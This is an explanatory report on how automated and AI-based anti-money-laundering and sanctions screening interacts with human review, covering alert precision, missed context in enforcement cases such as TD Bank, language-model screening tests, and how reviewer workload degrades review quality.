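# How Human Review Weakens When AI Risk Screening Runs at High Volume

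## How automated screening and human review work together

Banks, payment firms, insurers and other regulated businesses must look for signs of crime in the money they handle and tell the authorities what they find. This work is usually called anti-money laundering (AML), though it also covers sanctions evasion, terrorist financing and a good deal of fraud. Banks handle far too many payments for people to check each one, so software screens them all and passes a small share to people, who decide what to report.

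The *screen* is the screening software, whether it runs on fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model. An *alert* is an item the screen flags as possibly suspicious, and a *case* is an alert or group of alerts sent to a person for investigation. The *reviewer* is the person who closes, escalates or reports the case.

Automated screening does three main jobs. Transaction monitoring searches payments, mostly after they have gone through, for patterns that do not fit the customer. Sanctions and name screening checks the names of customers and payees against lists of people and firms that the bank must refuse or treat with extra care. Adverse-media checks search news and public records for reports that tie a customer to crime. Whitmore (2026), a former financial crime director at NatWest Group, describes a process that is much the same whatever triggers it: an input arrives, someone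 gathers and analyses data, someone decides, and an output follows.

### One payment, from score to report

Alderwick Bank, a US bank, and its customers and figures are all invented. One customer imports furniture and normally receives a few thousand dollars a week from shops. On a Tuesday, $48,000 arrives from a company that has never paid the importer before. On Wednesday, $46,500 leaves for an account abroad.

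Alderwick's screen compares the outgoing payment with the importer's history and with known laundering patterns, and gives it a risk score of 82 out of 100. The bank has set its *threshold*, the score at or above which an item goes to a reviewer, at 70, so the payment becomes an alert. If it had scored 65, nobody at the bank would have looked at it.

A first reviewer checks the customer's file for an obvious explanation of the transfer, finds none, and passes the alert up. In the arrangement Whitmore describes, reviewers at levels 1 and 2 gather data and mostly decide whether to close the matter or pass it on, while level 3 investigators examine it in depth and make the final decision. Some firms combine levels 1 and 2. At Alderwick, the second reviewer finds that the paying company is five weeks old. The investigator asks for the invoice, sees that it lists goods the importer has never sold,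 and decides to file a *suspicious activity report* (SAR). US financial firms must send this report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they have reason to suspect crime. Other countries have equivalents.

Whitmore stresses that the report calls for one individual's suspicion, not proof. This makes the process harder to score. A bank seldom learns whether a crime took place, so "truly reportable" can only mean something like "what a careful reviewer with all the facts would report". Every rate below depends on that judgement, and two careful reviewers will sometimes disagree.

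The importer's payment could have dropped out at the threshold, the first review, the second review, or the investigation. A payment that drops out wrongly tends to stay out, because later stages only receive what earlier ones pass along.

### Why most alerts are false even with a good screen

Alderwick handles 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 500 are reportable. Its screen flags 400 of those 500 and 1% of the other 999,500. To keep the arithmetic simple, each flagged transaction produces one alert and each alert becomes one case, though in a real bank a single report often covers many payments.

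| Alderwick Bank, one month (invented) | Reportable | Not reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 9,995 | 10,395 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,505 | 989,605 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of reportable items that a screen or a reviewer catches. The screen catches 400 out of 500, so its sensitivity is 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are reportable. The screen flags roughly 10,400 items, of which 400 are reportable, so its precision is 3.8%. A reviewer at Alderwick therefore opens about 26 alerts for each one that deserves a report.

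That looks like the output of a bad screen, but the screen is wrong about only one innocent payment in a hundred. The trouble is that innocent payments outnumber reportable ones by about 2,000 to one, so a small error rate on the huge group yields far more alerts than a high catch rate on the tiny one. If *b* is the share of all transactions that are reportable (the base rate), *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of innocent items that the screen flags, then

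precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

For Alderwick, *b* is 0.0005, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.01. Raising *s* hardly helps, because even a screen that caught all 500 reportable payments would have a precision of only 4.8% if it still flagged 1% of the others. Cutting *f* helps much more, but for half of Alderwick's alerts to be real, the screen could flag only 400 innocent payments a month instead of 9,995, a 25-fold reduction with no loss of sensitivity. Raising the threshold would send fewer innocent payments to reviewers, but the screen would probably also miss some of the 400 reportable payments it now catches.

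The screen's precision depends mostly on the base rate, the share of payments that are reportable. If one in a hundred payments were reportable, a screen with the same 80% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 45%. Precision alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a screen is built, and a bank that compares its figure with another bank's may mostly be measuring differences between their customers. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a screen that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of transactions correctly, compared with 99.0% for Alderwick's.

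Computer security teams, who review alerts about possible break-ins, have faced this problem for decades. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Stefan Axelsson with the formal argument that even a very accurate classifier produces an unmanageable number of false alarms when real attacks are rare. They also cite a measurement at one security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a real attack, compared with Alderwick's one in 26. Because the figure comes from a single centre outside finance, it shows how small the share of real alerts can be, but banks shouldn't expect the same rate.

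Banks rarely know their precision, since that would require the right answer for every alert. They use *yield* instead, the share of investigated items that lead to a report. Yield can differ from precision, and the two can match even when reviewers make many mistakes. Suppose Alderwick's reviewers report 300 of the 400 real cases, wrongly close the other 100, and report 100 innocent customers. They have filed 400 reports from 10,395 alerts, so the yield equals the precision, but 200 of their decisions are wrong.

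### Where AI sits in the process

False alerts are the main reason banks give for adding AI. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking supervisor, gives a typical account. Until 2020, most global banks ran large rules-based systems, and staff had to investigate every false alert manually. One of those banks concluded that further tuning of the rules would not be enough, so it worked with a cloud provider to build a platform that finds suspicious patterns of behaviour without relying solely on fixed rules.

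In the scoring stage, AI changes which payments become alerts. It can also group alerts. At Alderwick, the importer's incoming payment, the outgoing payment and a name match on the new payer might go to three reviewers as separate alerts, and each reviewer could find an innocent explanation. When the alerts are grouped into one case, they look more suspicious.

*Auto-closing* means that software closes an alert without a person looking at it. Whitmore reports that some firms use machine-learning models to auto-close obvious false positives. Auto-closing makes a queue look better whether or not it works well. If Alderwick auto-closed 5,000 alerts and 50 of them were reportable, the precision of the remaining queue would rise from 3.8% to 6.5% and reviewers would find their work more rewarding, but the bank's sensitivity would fall from 80% to 70%.

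Later in the process, AI gathers the customer's file, past transactions and details of the other parties as evidence. Whitmore thinks compliance managers worry far less about this because a person could do the same work given more time. That seems right for gathering the evidence but less clearly right for choosing what to include, since a reviewer who starts from a prepared summary can't easily notice what the software left out.

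Last, AI can draft the recommended decision and the reasons for it. The consultancy KPMG (2026) describes agentic systems (software that carries out a chain of steps by itself) that sort alerts, collect context, draft the investigator's narrative and escalate the cases that need human judgement. In that design, software also decides which cases people review. Sources differ on how far banks have automated this work. Whitmore writes that firms have automated financial crime work partly, but not from end to end. Raymond Chan, who heads enforcement and AML at the HKMA, told a conference in 2026 that AI applications now sometimes make decisions rather than only assist, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). Both can be true, since a bank may let software close alerts automatically while people still decide whether to report.

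### How widely banks use it

The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use AI, but this counts AI for any purpose, so it doesn't show how many use it for risk screening.

In November 2025 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) reported that 48 institutions had studied the use of AI in their AML monitoring. More than 30% already used it, and the HKMA expected the share to pass 80% within 12 to 24 months, according to the Hong Kong law firm Timothy Loh. That forecast is based on banks' plans. *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (Chan, 2026), a letter sent to banks the following June, suggests the plans are progressing. More banks were adopting or exploring a rebuild of their whole monitoring process, and the HKMA had arranged a workshop on agentic AI for the next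 day.

Worldwide adoption is more modest. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. About 52% used AI for AML and customer identity checks, but only 24% had fully deployed it, and the other 28% were still piloting or developing it. The firms volunteered and reported their own AI use, and more than half were fintechs, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary bank.

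The best recent evidence on how much freedom firms give the software comes from Britain and covers all of a firm's business, not only AML. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 105 firms detailed questions about AI agents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results. Eighty per cent used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that act but need human approval for some steps. Only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. If AML departments resemble the rest of their firms, a person usually decides with an AI's work in front of them.

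None of these figures separates all five places that AI can occupy. The closest to a breakdown by task is a survey by Hawk AI, which sells such systems, and the research firm Chartis Research. Banks reported working use of AI in transaction monitoring (22%), sanctions screening (16%), case management and investigations (12%) and regulatory reporting (9%). A vendor has reasons to want adoption to look high, so these percentages may be too high. The ordering is more believable, with AI more common in finding alerts than in investigating them. Supervisors may not produce better figures soon. Only 24% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collect data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

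### What good review consists of

If Alderwick's reviewers closed all 10,395 alerts unread, they would clear the queue in an afternoon and be right 96% of the time, because 96% of the alerts are false. But they would miss all 400 real cases. Reporting every alert would also clear the queue and would catch every real case, but the authorities would receive 9,995 reports about innocent customers.

A review process therefore has to catch reportable cases *and* clear innocent ones, and a team can easily improve its figure for one by doing worse on the other. It also has to record its reasons clearly enough for someone else to examine and accept them later. Time per case and queue length measure only how quickly reviewers decide. Speed does matter. FinCEN's $80 million penalty against the broker Canaccord Genuity in March 2026 rested partly on an under-resourced AML programme that failed to detect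 and report suspicious activity in time. But closing an alert wrongly shortens the queue as much as closing it correctly, so an empty queue doesn't show that a team has enough staff to handle its cases properly.

Ndichu and colleagues, again writing about computer security, define separate measures for the share of alerts on which nobody made a decision and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A team can make a decision on every alert all day while its accuracy steadily declines.

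The written reasons matter most when someone reopens old decisions. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks and federal savings associations, issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank. The regulator said the bank had greatly expanded its payment processing from 2020 without controls to match. According to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), the bank agreed to hire a consultant to review its past monitoring and determine whether it should have filed more reports or needed to correct old ones.

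A consultant doing that at Alderwick would depend heavily on the case notes. If the first reviewer had closed the importer's alert with "activity consistent with customer profile", the consultant would have to reinvestigate the payment from the beginning. If the reviewer had instead recorded the new payer, the one-day turnaround and the document that explained them, the consultant could check the decision.

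## Finding the signals an automated screen misses

Alderwick's screen flagged the furniture importer's payment because it did not fit the customer's history. The two facts that settled the case, the paying company's age and the odd invoice, did not affect the score. If the customer had been a seasonal wholesaler whose account regularly swung by $50,000 a week, the same payment might have scored 55 and gone through without review, despite the new payer and odd invoice.

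A risk score reflects only the data the bank supplies and the comparisons developers built into the screen. Someone who knows the customer can add what is in the account-opening file, what happened at the branch counter, or what would seem strange to anyone in the customer's trade, such as furniture. A better model would address only some of the reasons this context is missing.

### Facts that never reach the screen

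TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, automatically monitored only about 8% of its transaction volume, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank admitted as part of its guilty plea in 2024. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its automated monitoring excluded all domestic automated clearing house payments (the batch transfers that Americans use for wages and bills), most cheques, and transfers between TD's own accounts. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion. Many were low-risk, so TD may have missed less than 92% of the crime. But changing the alert thresholds could not have flagged any of these transactions, because the system did not screen them.

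The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued its own order against TD in 2024, finding long-standing, systemic breakdowns in transaction monitoring. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. TD's plea agreement with the Department of Justice required it to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

Even when TD monitored a transaction, its data could omit who controlled the money. Between 2018 and 2021, a launderer whom staff called David moved about $474 million through TD branches, mostly by depositing cash into other people's accounts. One day in July 2020, he carried out a $372,000 cash transaction while the account holder sat in the background. Any teller could see that David controlled the money. But the bank's cash-reporting form came prefilled with the account holder's name, and staff failed to name David on 564 of these reports, which made it look as if the account holders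 were depositing their own cash.

Some TD tellers reported what they had noticed to the compliance team on an internal referral form. No bank can turn everything a teller notices into a data field, so some facts reach compliance only through referrals. But the team was short of staff and had a backlog. To reduce it, a manager approved a procedure in August 2020 that let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals about a customer unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several branch employees concluded that the bank was comfortable with the activity.

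Facts can also go missing by accident. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority assessed more than 150 firms. Its report, *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), describes a wholesale bank where a data feed between two internal systems failed. A set of transactions went unscreened for a long time, and routine monitoring did not catch the problem.

### Related accounts scored one at a time

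In a hypothetical case, five cleaning firms that bank with Alderwick each pay $9,000 a month to the same supplier abroad. The sum is ordinary for firms of their size, and each payment scores about 20. The account-opening records show that one person signs for all five. A reviewer who saw the five accounts together would want to know what the supplier sells, but a screen that scores each account separately does not connect them.

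TD had a real group of this kind. From March 2021, at least five shell companies, supposedly in the jewellery trade, moved about $123 million through the bank. They shared signatories, which TD knew from the day the accounts opened. The group paid cash into one account and quickly moved it to the others by internal transfer, which TD's rules for fast-moving money did not cover. The main account never set off an automated alert. Linking the accounts would have helped, but a rule for large business cash deposits, which TD had switched off in 2011, could have helped too. The Department of Justice calculated that this rule alone would have produced about 161 alerts on the main account.

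Links through ownership are harder to find because the bank may not hold the information. The FCA found that some firms struggled to connect customers and payees to sanctioned people when the ownership chain had several layers, or when only outside intelligence revealed the connection.

### Thresholds set for an older business

TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals by phone, in 2017. In August 2020 it added Zelle payments to two rules designed for wire transfers. These flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. A personal customer could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so the activity the rules would flag could not, for practical purposes, occur. In July 2021 TD executives nevertheless told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle with these rules. TD also applied the same dollar thresholds to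 a Fortune 500 company and a sole trader.

Community Federal Savings Bank is much smaller, with about $866 million in assets, but it provides US dollar accounts for the money-transfer firm Wise and issues Crypto.com's prepaid card, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. The bank had already signed an agreement with the OCC in 2020 that required a plan for controlling its money-laundering risk. Its payment processing then grew, including payments that involved foreign banks.

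According to the OCC's *Consent Order* of April 2026, Community Federal did not adequately adjust its filters and thresholds to that growth. The bank also used a second automated system to sort the alerts from the first. Because of faults in its logic, data and methodology, the second system automatically closed alerts that should have gone to further review, and it closed "a very high percentage" of all the alerts it received. The bank did not understand what some of its payment customers did or why they were sending the money, and its internal auditor did not test high-risk areas effectively. Community Federal neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the OCC imposed no fine. The bank told American Banker that it had been investing in improvements since mid-2024.

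The OCC did not publish the faulty logic, but a sensible rule could go wrong in this way. Suppose Alderwick auto-closes any alert on a payment smaller than three times the customer's monthly average. That may be reasonable for a corner shop. Alderwick then takes on a payment processor that handles money for 3,000 online shops and averages $20 million a month. The rule now closes alerts on nearly every payment the processor makes, even if the payment would look strange in the account of the shop behind it.

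The two banks' failures call for different checks. At Community Federal, a reviewer could have found the mistakes by checking a few hundred auto-closed alerts. At TD, the excluded payments had no alerts or scores, so even a thorough check of closed alerts would have missed them. To find that kind of gap, a bank has to compare everything it processes with everything it screens.

### Crime patterns with no past examples

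A statistical model finds cases that resemble its training examples, and many firms have almost no examples of true sanctions matches. Among firms that reported on their automated and repeat sanctions screening to the FCA, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022. For payments, the figure was 98%. A model trained on one such firm's history would learn only from names that were not true matches.

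New methods also differ from old ones in the feature that the screen relies on. One bank in the FCA review received an alert on a payment that turned out to involve controlled goods bound for Russia. When staff checked the customer's history, they found an earlier, similar transaction that had passed screening because a logistics company in a third country had obscured the destination.

Analysts can sometimes spot a pattern well before a bank has enough examples to train a model. In 2019 a small analysis team at TD noticed accounts that received money in the United States and emptied it through cash machines in Colombia. The team identified 74 such accounts, some opened on the same day with the same address, and recommended searching for others. TD adopted none of the team's recommendations over the next eighteen months. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in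 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Many of those withdrawals may have been innocent, but TD never built a rule to detect the pattern its team had described.

### Names that need knowledge of language or place

Most name screening uses fuzzy matching, which scores how closely the letters or words of two names agree. The FCA tested firms' systems with sanctioned names. When the names matched exactly, 90% of the alerts identified the right party, but small changes in spelling reduced this to 75%. Some failures had simple causes. A title such as "Sheikh" before a name can lower the score below the threshold, some systems skipped one-word names by default, and some names exceeded the system's character limit and failed without raising an alert.

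Recognizing other variants takes knowledge of a language. A Turkish bank, for example, may write the Arabic name Abd al-Rahman as Abdurrahman. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested a fuzzy screen on synthetic customers based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. The screen found all 200 people whose names appeared exactly as listed, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Adding embeddings, which turn names into numbers so that software can compare them across spellings and alphabets, raised this to 74%. Embeddings also raised detection of Turkish versions of Cyrillic names from 90.5% to 96%.

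Not knowing a language also produces false alerts. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, both called Khalid Mehmood. A rule-based matcher scored the pair 0.98 out of 1, although the men have different identity numbers and different fathers. A reviewer who knew how common the name is would have checked those details first.

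Information about places also goes out of date. TD kept a current list of high-risk countries but monitored payments against a shorter one that it had not updated since 2013. Jamaica and the Dominican Republic were missing from the shorter list until at least December 2023, although employees had repeatedly reported suspicious cash-machine activity involving such countries.

### How a model learns from past mistakes

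A bank's one large supply of training data is often its reviewers' past decisions. Training on these decisions can turn a temporary lapse into a permanent rule. The following figures for Alderwick are invented.

Last year the bank's old screen produced 1,000 alerts on payments like the importer's, where money arrived from a new payer and was sent abroad within a day. A careful reviewer would have reported 100 of them. But the team was behind on its targets, and it reported 10 and closed the other 990. Another 500 payments with the same pattern scored below the threshold, and nobody looked at them.

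1. Alderwick trains a new model on these decisions. Each closed alert counts as an innocent payment, so the model learns that the pattern is suspicious 1% of the time. The true figure is 10%.
2. The 500 unreviewed payments have no decision attached. If the developers leave them out, the model learns nothing from them. If they count them as innocent because no report exists, the estimate falls further, to 10 out of 1,500, or 0.7%.
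3. The developers test the model on past decisions that they kept out of training. The same hurried team made those decisions, so the model scores well when it repeats the team's errors.
4. The bank lets software auto-close any alert with an estimated risk below 2%. The whole pattern now disappears from the queue, including the 10 cases a year that the tired reviewers used to catch.
5. A year later Alderwick retrains the model. No reviewer has seen the pattern in the meantime, so no new decision contradicts the old ones.

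At the start, the pattern was more than twice as risky as the average alert at Alderwick, where 3.8% of alerts are reportable. The model now ranks it at about a quarter of the average risk. This can happen even with a good algorithm, and a more accurate one would reproduce the closures more closely.

Analysts sometimes close cases in a hurry. The FCA describes analysts at a wholesale bank who were under pressure to meet internal targets and skipped a mandatory escalation step. They missed that salary payments were connected to a sanctioned owner's ships, and the bank processed the payments. A model trained on that team's files would have learned to classify such payments as harmless.

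A bank can interrupt the cycle by having experienced staff recheck some closures before using them for training, and by investigating a below-threshold sample, a random selection of items that the screen did not send to anyone. TD's compliance officer explained below-threshold sampling to colleagues in 2018, but by then the bank had effectively stopped doing it, and through 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 monitoring rules.

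### What language models add

The main counterargument is that automated screens are improving. Language models are trained on far more text about names, places and trades than any reviewer has read, and in several recent tests they beat older methods by a wide margin.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compared four families of language models with fuzzy matching. The two Federal Reserve economists took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and paired each with an identical string, an unrelated one, a harmless variant such as "Ltd" for "Limited", and a similar string that belonged to someone else. Compared with the best fuzzy method, the larger models produced 92% fewer false matches and found 11% more true ones. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield propose sending them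 only the uncertain pairs, which cut the running time by 45% without loss of accuracy. The test left out people's names and covered only ten countries, all with main languages that use the Roman alphabet, so it avoided much of what makes real sanctions lists difficult to screen.

Smith and colleagues used harder material. Their 755,540 pairs of records came from 293 sources, in several alphabets, and professional analysts judged most of the pairs. The best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 99.0%, against 91.3% for the rules that had been in production. F1 combines sensitivity and precision, but the two separate figures matter more to a compliance manager. The table shows both, alongside the results from *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), which tested the sorting of money-laundering alerts on synthetic data.

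| Test | Method | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, matching names and records | Production rules | 99.4% | 84.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.1% | 99.1% |
| Torres and colleagues, sorting alerts | Rules | 78% | 18% |
| | Machine learning on payment networks | 71% | 46% |
| | Language model, alert only | 60% | 31% |
| | Language model with context and checks | 75% | 53% |

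In the matching test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a better F1 score than the rules but missed about 8% of true matches, compared with 0.6% for the rules. The models' mistakes clustered in names written in two different alphabets and in small discrepancies, such as a date that was off by one day, which they treated as proof that the records described different people. The precision figures would not carry over to a bank, because 77% of the test pairs were true matches.

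The alert-sorting results are the most relevant to missing context. The language model did worse than ordinary machine learning when it was given only the alert and its transactions. When Torres and colleagues added the customer's profile, the bank's policies, linked transactions and similar past cases, sensitivity rose from 60% to 73%. It reached 75% when they also altered or removed key evidence to check whether the model's answer changed accordingly. The simple rules still had slightly higher sensitivity, but the model was about three times as precise. The past cases were tidy, software-generated summaries, and a real customer file would be messier.

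Huyut gave three open models a written policy and had them decide which sanctions alerts to close. A bank can run models of this kind on its own computers. For comparison, a simple rule closed an alert only when the customer's date of birth conflicted with the list. The rule sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to the next level of review, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. Most of the reduction came from customers who had the same date of birth as a listed person but a different surname, whom a date rule cannot clear.

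The three models wrongly closed the alerts of 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people, while the rule missed nobody, and all three models failed a safety test that Huyut had fixed in advance. These results exclude 21 customers, whom Huyut removed after discovering that the program generating them had given them dates of birth that conflicted with the list. The rule had closed their alerts correctly under the policy, but the first scoring counted those closures as misses. With those customers included, the models missed about 2%, which looked no worse than the rule, and all three passed the test.

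DeepSeek's model erred mostly by treating small date differences as conflicts, which the policy expressly forbade. Google's Gemma tended to treat a reordered or mistyped name as a different one. Alibaba's Qwen missed 24 people, and in 17 of those cases its own written assessment pointed towards escalation. Software can easily catch such contradictions, and Huyut suggests leaving the date check to a rule and having people review a sample of the alerts the models close. But 83 of the 1,200 listed people never raised an alert in the fuzzy screen, several times as many as any model missed, so a bank in this position would gain more from improving the search than from improving decisions on alerts.

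Some organisations try to catch errors by having models check each other. OpenSanctions, which compiles sanctions data, describes its own experiment in *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026). One model decides whether two records match, a second looks for reasons to distrust the decision, and a person reviews any disagreements. This should help when one model misreads evidence in the record, but both models can agree and be wrong if the record lacks the decisive fact.

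None of these tests compared a model with a bank's working reviewers, so they show that models outperform rules but not yet that they outperform people. Newer models have since surpassed several of those tested and would probably make fewer mistakes with dates and spellings, but they still could not have identified David from a form that left out his name.

### Checking what the screen receives

The OCC requires Community Federal to have controls that confirm its monitoring works as intended whenever it launches a product or enters a new line of business. Law360's *Community Banks Order Signals Fintech Partnership Scrutiny* advises banks to retest thresholds when they add products or customers. A bank can start by listing what a reviewer would need to know and checking whether the screen receives that information.

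1. **List the facts.** Before launch, ask two or three experienced reviewers and someone who understands the product what would make a payment look wrong. Have them write down the facts they would look for, without regard to which data the bank already collects.
2. **Find where each fact is.** It may be in a database, a scanned form, a partner's file or a branch employee's memory.
3. **Follow a real payment.** Check that each fact arrives in the screen with a usable value. A design document will not reveal a failed feed, and the FCA found customer records with placeholder dates of birth.
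4. **Make the screen react.** Run a test payment that ought to produce an alert, then change one fact and see whether the score moves. This would have exposed TD's Zelle rules in an afternoon.
5. **Deal with the gaps.** Where a fact can't reach the screen, give staff a way to report it and keep software from auto-closing alerts that depend on it.
6. **Repeat the check** when volumes or customer types change.

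For the payment processor with 3,000 online shops, Alderwick's list might begin like this (all invented):

| Fact a reviewer would need | Where it is | Does the screen receive it? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which shop each payment belongs to | Processor's daily file | No, only the daily total | Load the file before launch |
| What the shop sells and its expected sales | Free text on the application form | No | Turn both into data fields |
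| Other shops with the same owner | Ownership records | Yes, but it scores each shop alone | Group alerts by owner |
| Whether the shop really trades | Nowhere | No | Have staff check a sample of shops; no auto-closing for new ones |

The last row is the one that a team working only from its existing data would never have written.

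## Matching the number of cases to reviewers' time

Adding more facts to a screen usually gives reviewers more to read. Once Alderwick loads the payment processor's daily file and stops auto-closing alerts on new shops, its reviewers will have to open those alerts, and the bank needs to know whether they have enough time.

### The staffing sum

Suppose an Alderwick reviewer needs 30 minutes for an average alert and has 120 working hours a month after leave, training and meetings. The reviewer can then handle 240 alerts a month. The screen produces about 10,400, so the bank needs 10,400 / 240 = 43.3 reviewers, which rounds up to 44. As before, Alderwick's figures are invented.

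Handling time matters most in this calculation, and few firms publish theirs, so a bank should time its own cases. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system, assumes a median of six minutes a case and notes that no public source exists for the figure. A few long cases raise the average to about seven minutes, and the calculation has to use the average, so Alderwick would need 11 people. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes an alert, which would require 29.

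The half hour also leaves out most of the work on real cases. Investigators often spend several hours writing the narrative for one SAR, according to *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), a paper on software for drafting SARs. If Alderwick files 400 reports a month and each takes three hours to write, it needs ten more people.

A more precise screen therefore saves less time than its precision suggests. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a model for detecting money mules, people who pass criminals' money through their accounts. After a bank began using the model, monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The developers argue that the burden on analysts did not grow in proportion, because more of the alerts were productive. Analysts said the model's written explanations made alerts easier to sort, but they had 43% more alerts to open, and productive alerts usually take the longest to review.

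Some banks start with the team they have and raise the alert threshold until the team can handle the number of alerts. *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) calls AML compliance "fundamentally a resource-allocation problem", and in that sense every threshold is partly a staffing decision. But a higher threshold can also miss more laundering. In the Rwandan work, the model's strictest setting produced few enough alerts for a small team but caught only about 3.8% of the laundering.

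If Alderwick's alerts double to 20,800 a month and it still has 44 reviewers, each reviewer will have 473 alerts a month and about 15 minutes per alert. Reviews will get shorter even if no manager orders it.

### How queues behave near capacity

Reviewers who insist on their 30 minutes will fall behind instead, and cases will wait. In the simplest model from queueing theory,

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

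Capacity and arrivals are measured in cases per day, and the result is the total number of days a case spends waiting and being reviewed. The model treats the team as one fast reviewer who takes the oldest case first. It assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average and that some take much longer to review than others.

The formula has two steps behind it. If a team can finish *m* cases a day and receives *a*, random bunching leaves an average of *a* / (*m* − *a*) cases in the system at any time. Dividing by the *a* cases that arrive each day gives the average stay, 1 / (*m* − *a*). For a team that can finish 100 cases a day:

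| Arrivals per day | Average cases in the system | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0.05 days |
| 90 | 9 | 0.1 days |
| 95 | 19 | 0.2 days |
| 99 | 99 | 1 day |

Arrivals rise by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, but the time rises twentyfold. The times at the top are too short for a real team, since 0.05 of a six-hour working day is 18 minutes and one person needs 30 minutes to read an Alderwick alert. The model is more realistic near capacity, because waiting takes up most of the time there.

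Once arrivals reach 100 a day, the average never settles. At 110 a day, the backlog grows by ten cases a day, reaching 200 after a month of 20 working days. It keeps growing until the bank adds reviewers, the existing ones work faster, or somebody discards cases.

A bank that hires exactly as many people as the staffing sum requires has almost no protection against this. Alderwick's 44 reviewers can finish 528 alerts a day, and 520 arrive. A team this large copes well with random variation, and the formula gives an average stay of only an eighth of a day. But each reviewer handles 12 alerts a day and the team has spare capacity for only eight, so one resignation would make the backlog grow. Even with the full team, a backlog of 500 alerts, less than a day's arrivals, would take 63 working days to clear.

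Staffing for the average workload can also leave too few reviewers for busy periods. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) used several datasets to simulate how many events a fraud system would send to people. In one dataset, the average was 46% of events. A team that could review 50% would still have been over capacity in about 41% of the simulated periods, and in at least one period in twenty, every event went to review.

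*PixSim* allows some slack by giving six analysts the number of alerts that would keep five fully busy. At that ratio, Alderwick would need 64 people to review its alerts and write its reports, compared with 44 in the first calculation.

Poor review may add to the number of cases arriving. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) model academic journals that use AI to check papers before scarce human reviewers assess them. They cite research showing that the number of submissions and the accuracy of review reinforce each other. A bank could have a similar problem if customers whose alerts it wrongly closed kept setting off new ones, though this is only an analogy.

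### What reviewers drop when they have half the time

One of the most detailed accounts of hurried review comes from a laboratory that checks cervical smears. The work resembles an AML reviewer's. A machine scans each slide and picks out 22 fields of view. A technician looks at those fields and either clears the slide or examines all of it by hand.

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tracked three technicians as they reviewed 9,667 slides over eight weeks. The technicians first worked at their usual pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally aimed for a target about 15% higher. Their average output rose from about 87 slides a day to 118, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes.

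In interviews afterwards, the technicians said they had stopped looking outside the 22 fields. They treated subtle changes as normal, although such changes would usually have led them to examine the whole slide. The share of slides examined in full fell from 25.2% to 20.1%. The technicians no longer showed difficult slides to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

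The expectation of speed was enough to weaken review, even though the reviewers were not short of time. The target was not compulsory, and in the last phase they ran out of slides before the end of the shift.

Patent examiners also review less thoroughly when they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), used 1.4 million US applications to follow individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents, for example, gets 45.1 hours at one grade and 23.4 at a higher one. After promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which often require combining several earlier documents. As their time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as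 much as 9 to 19 percentage points.

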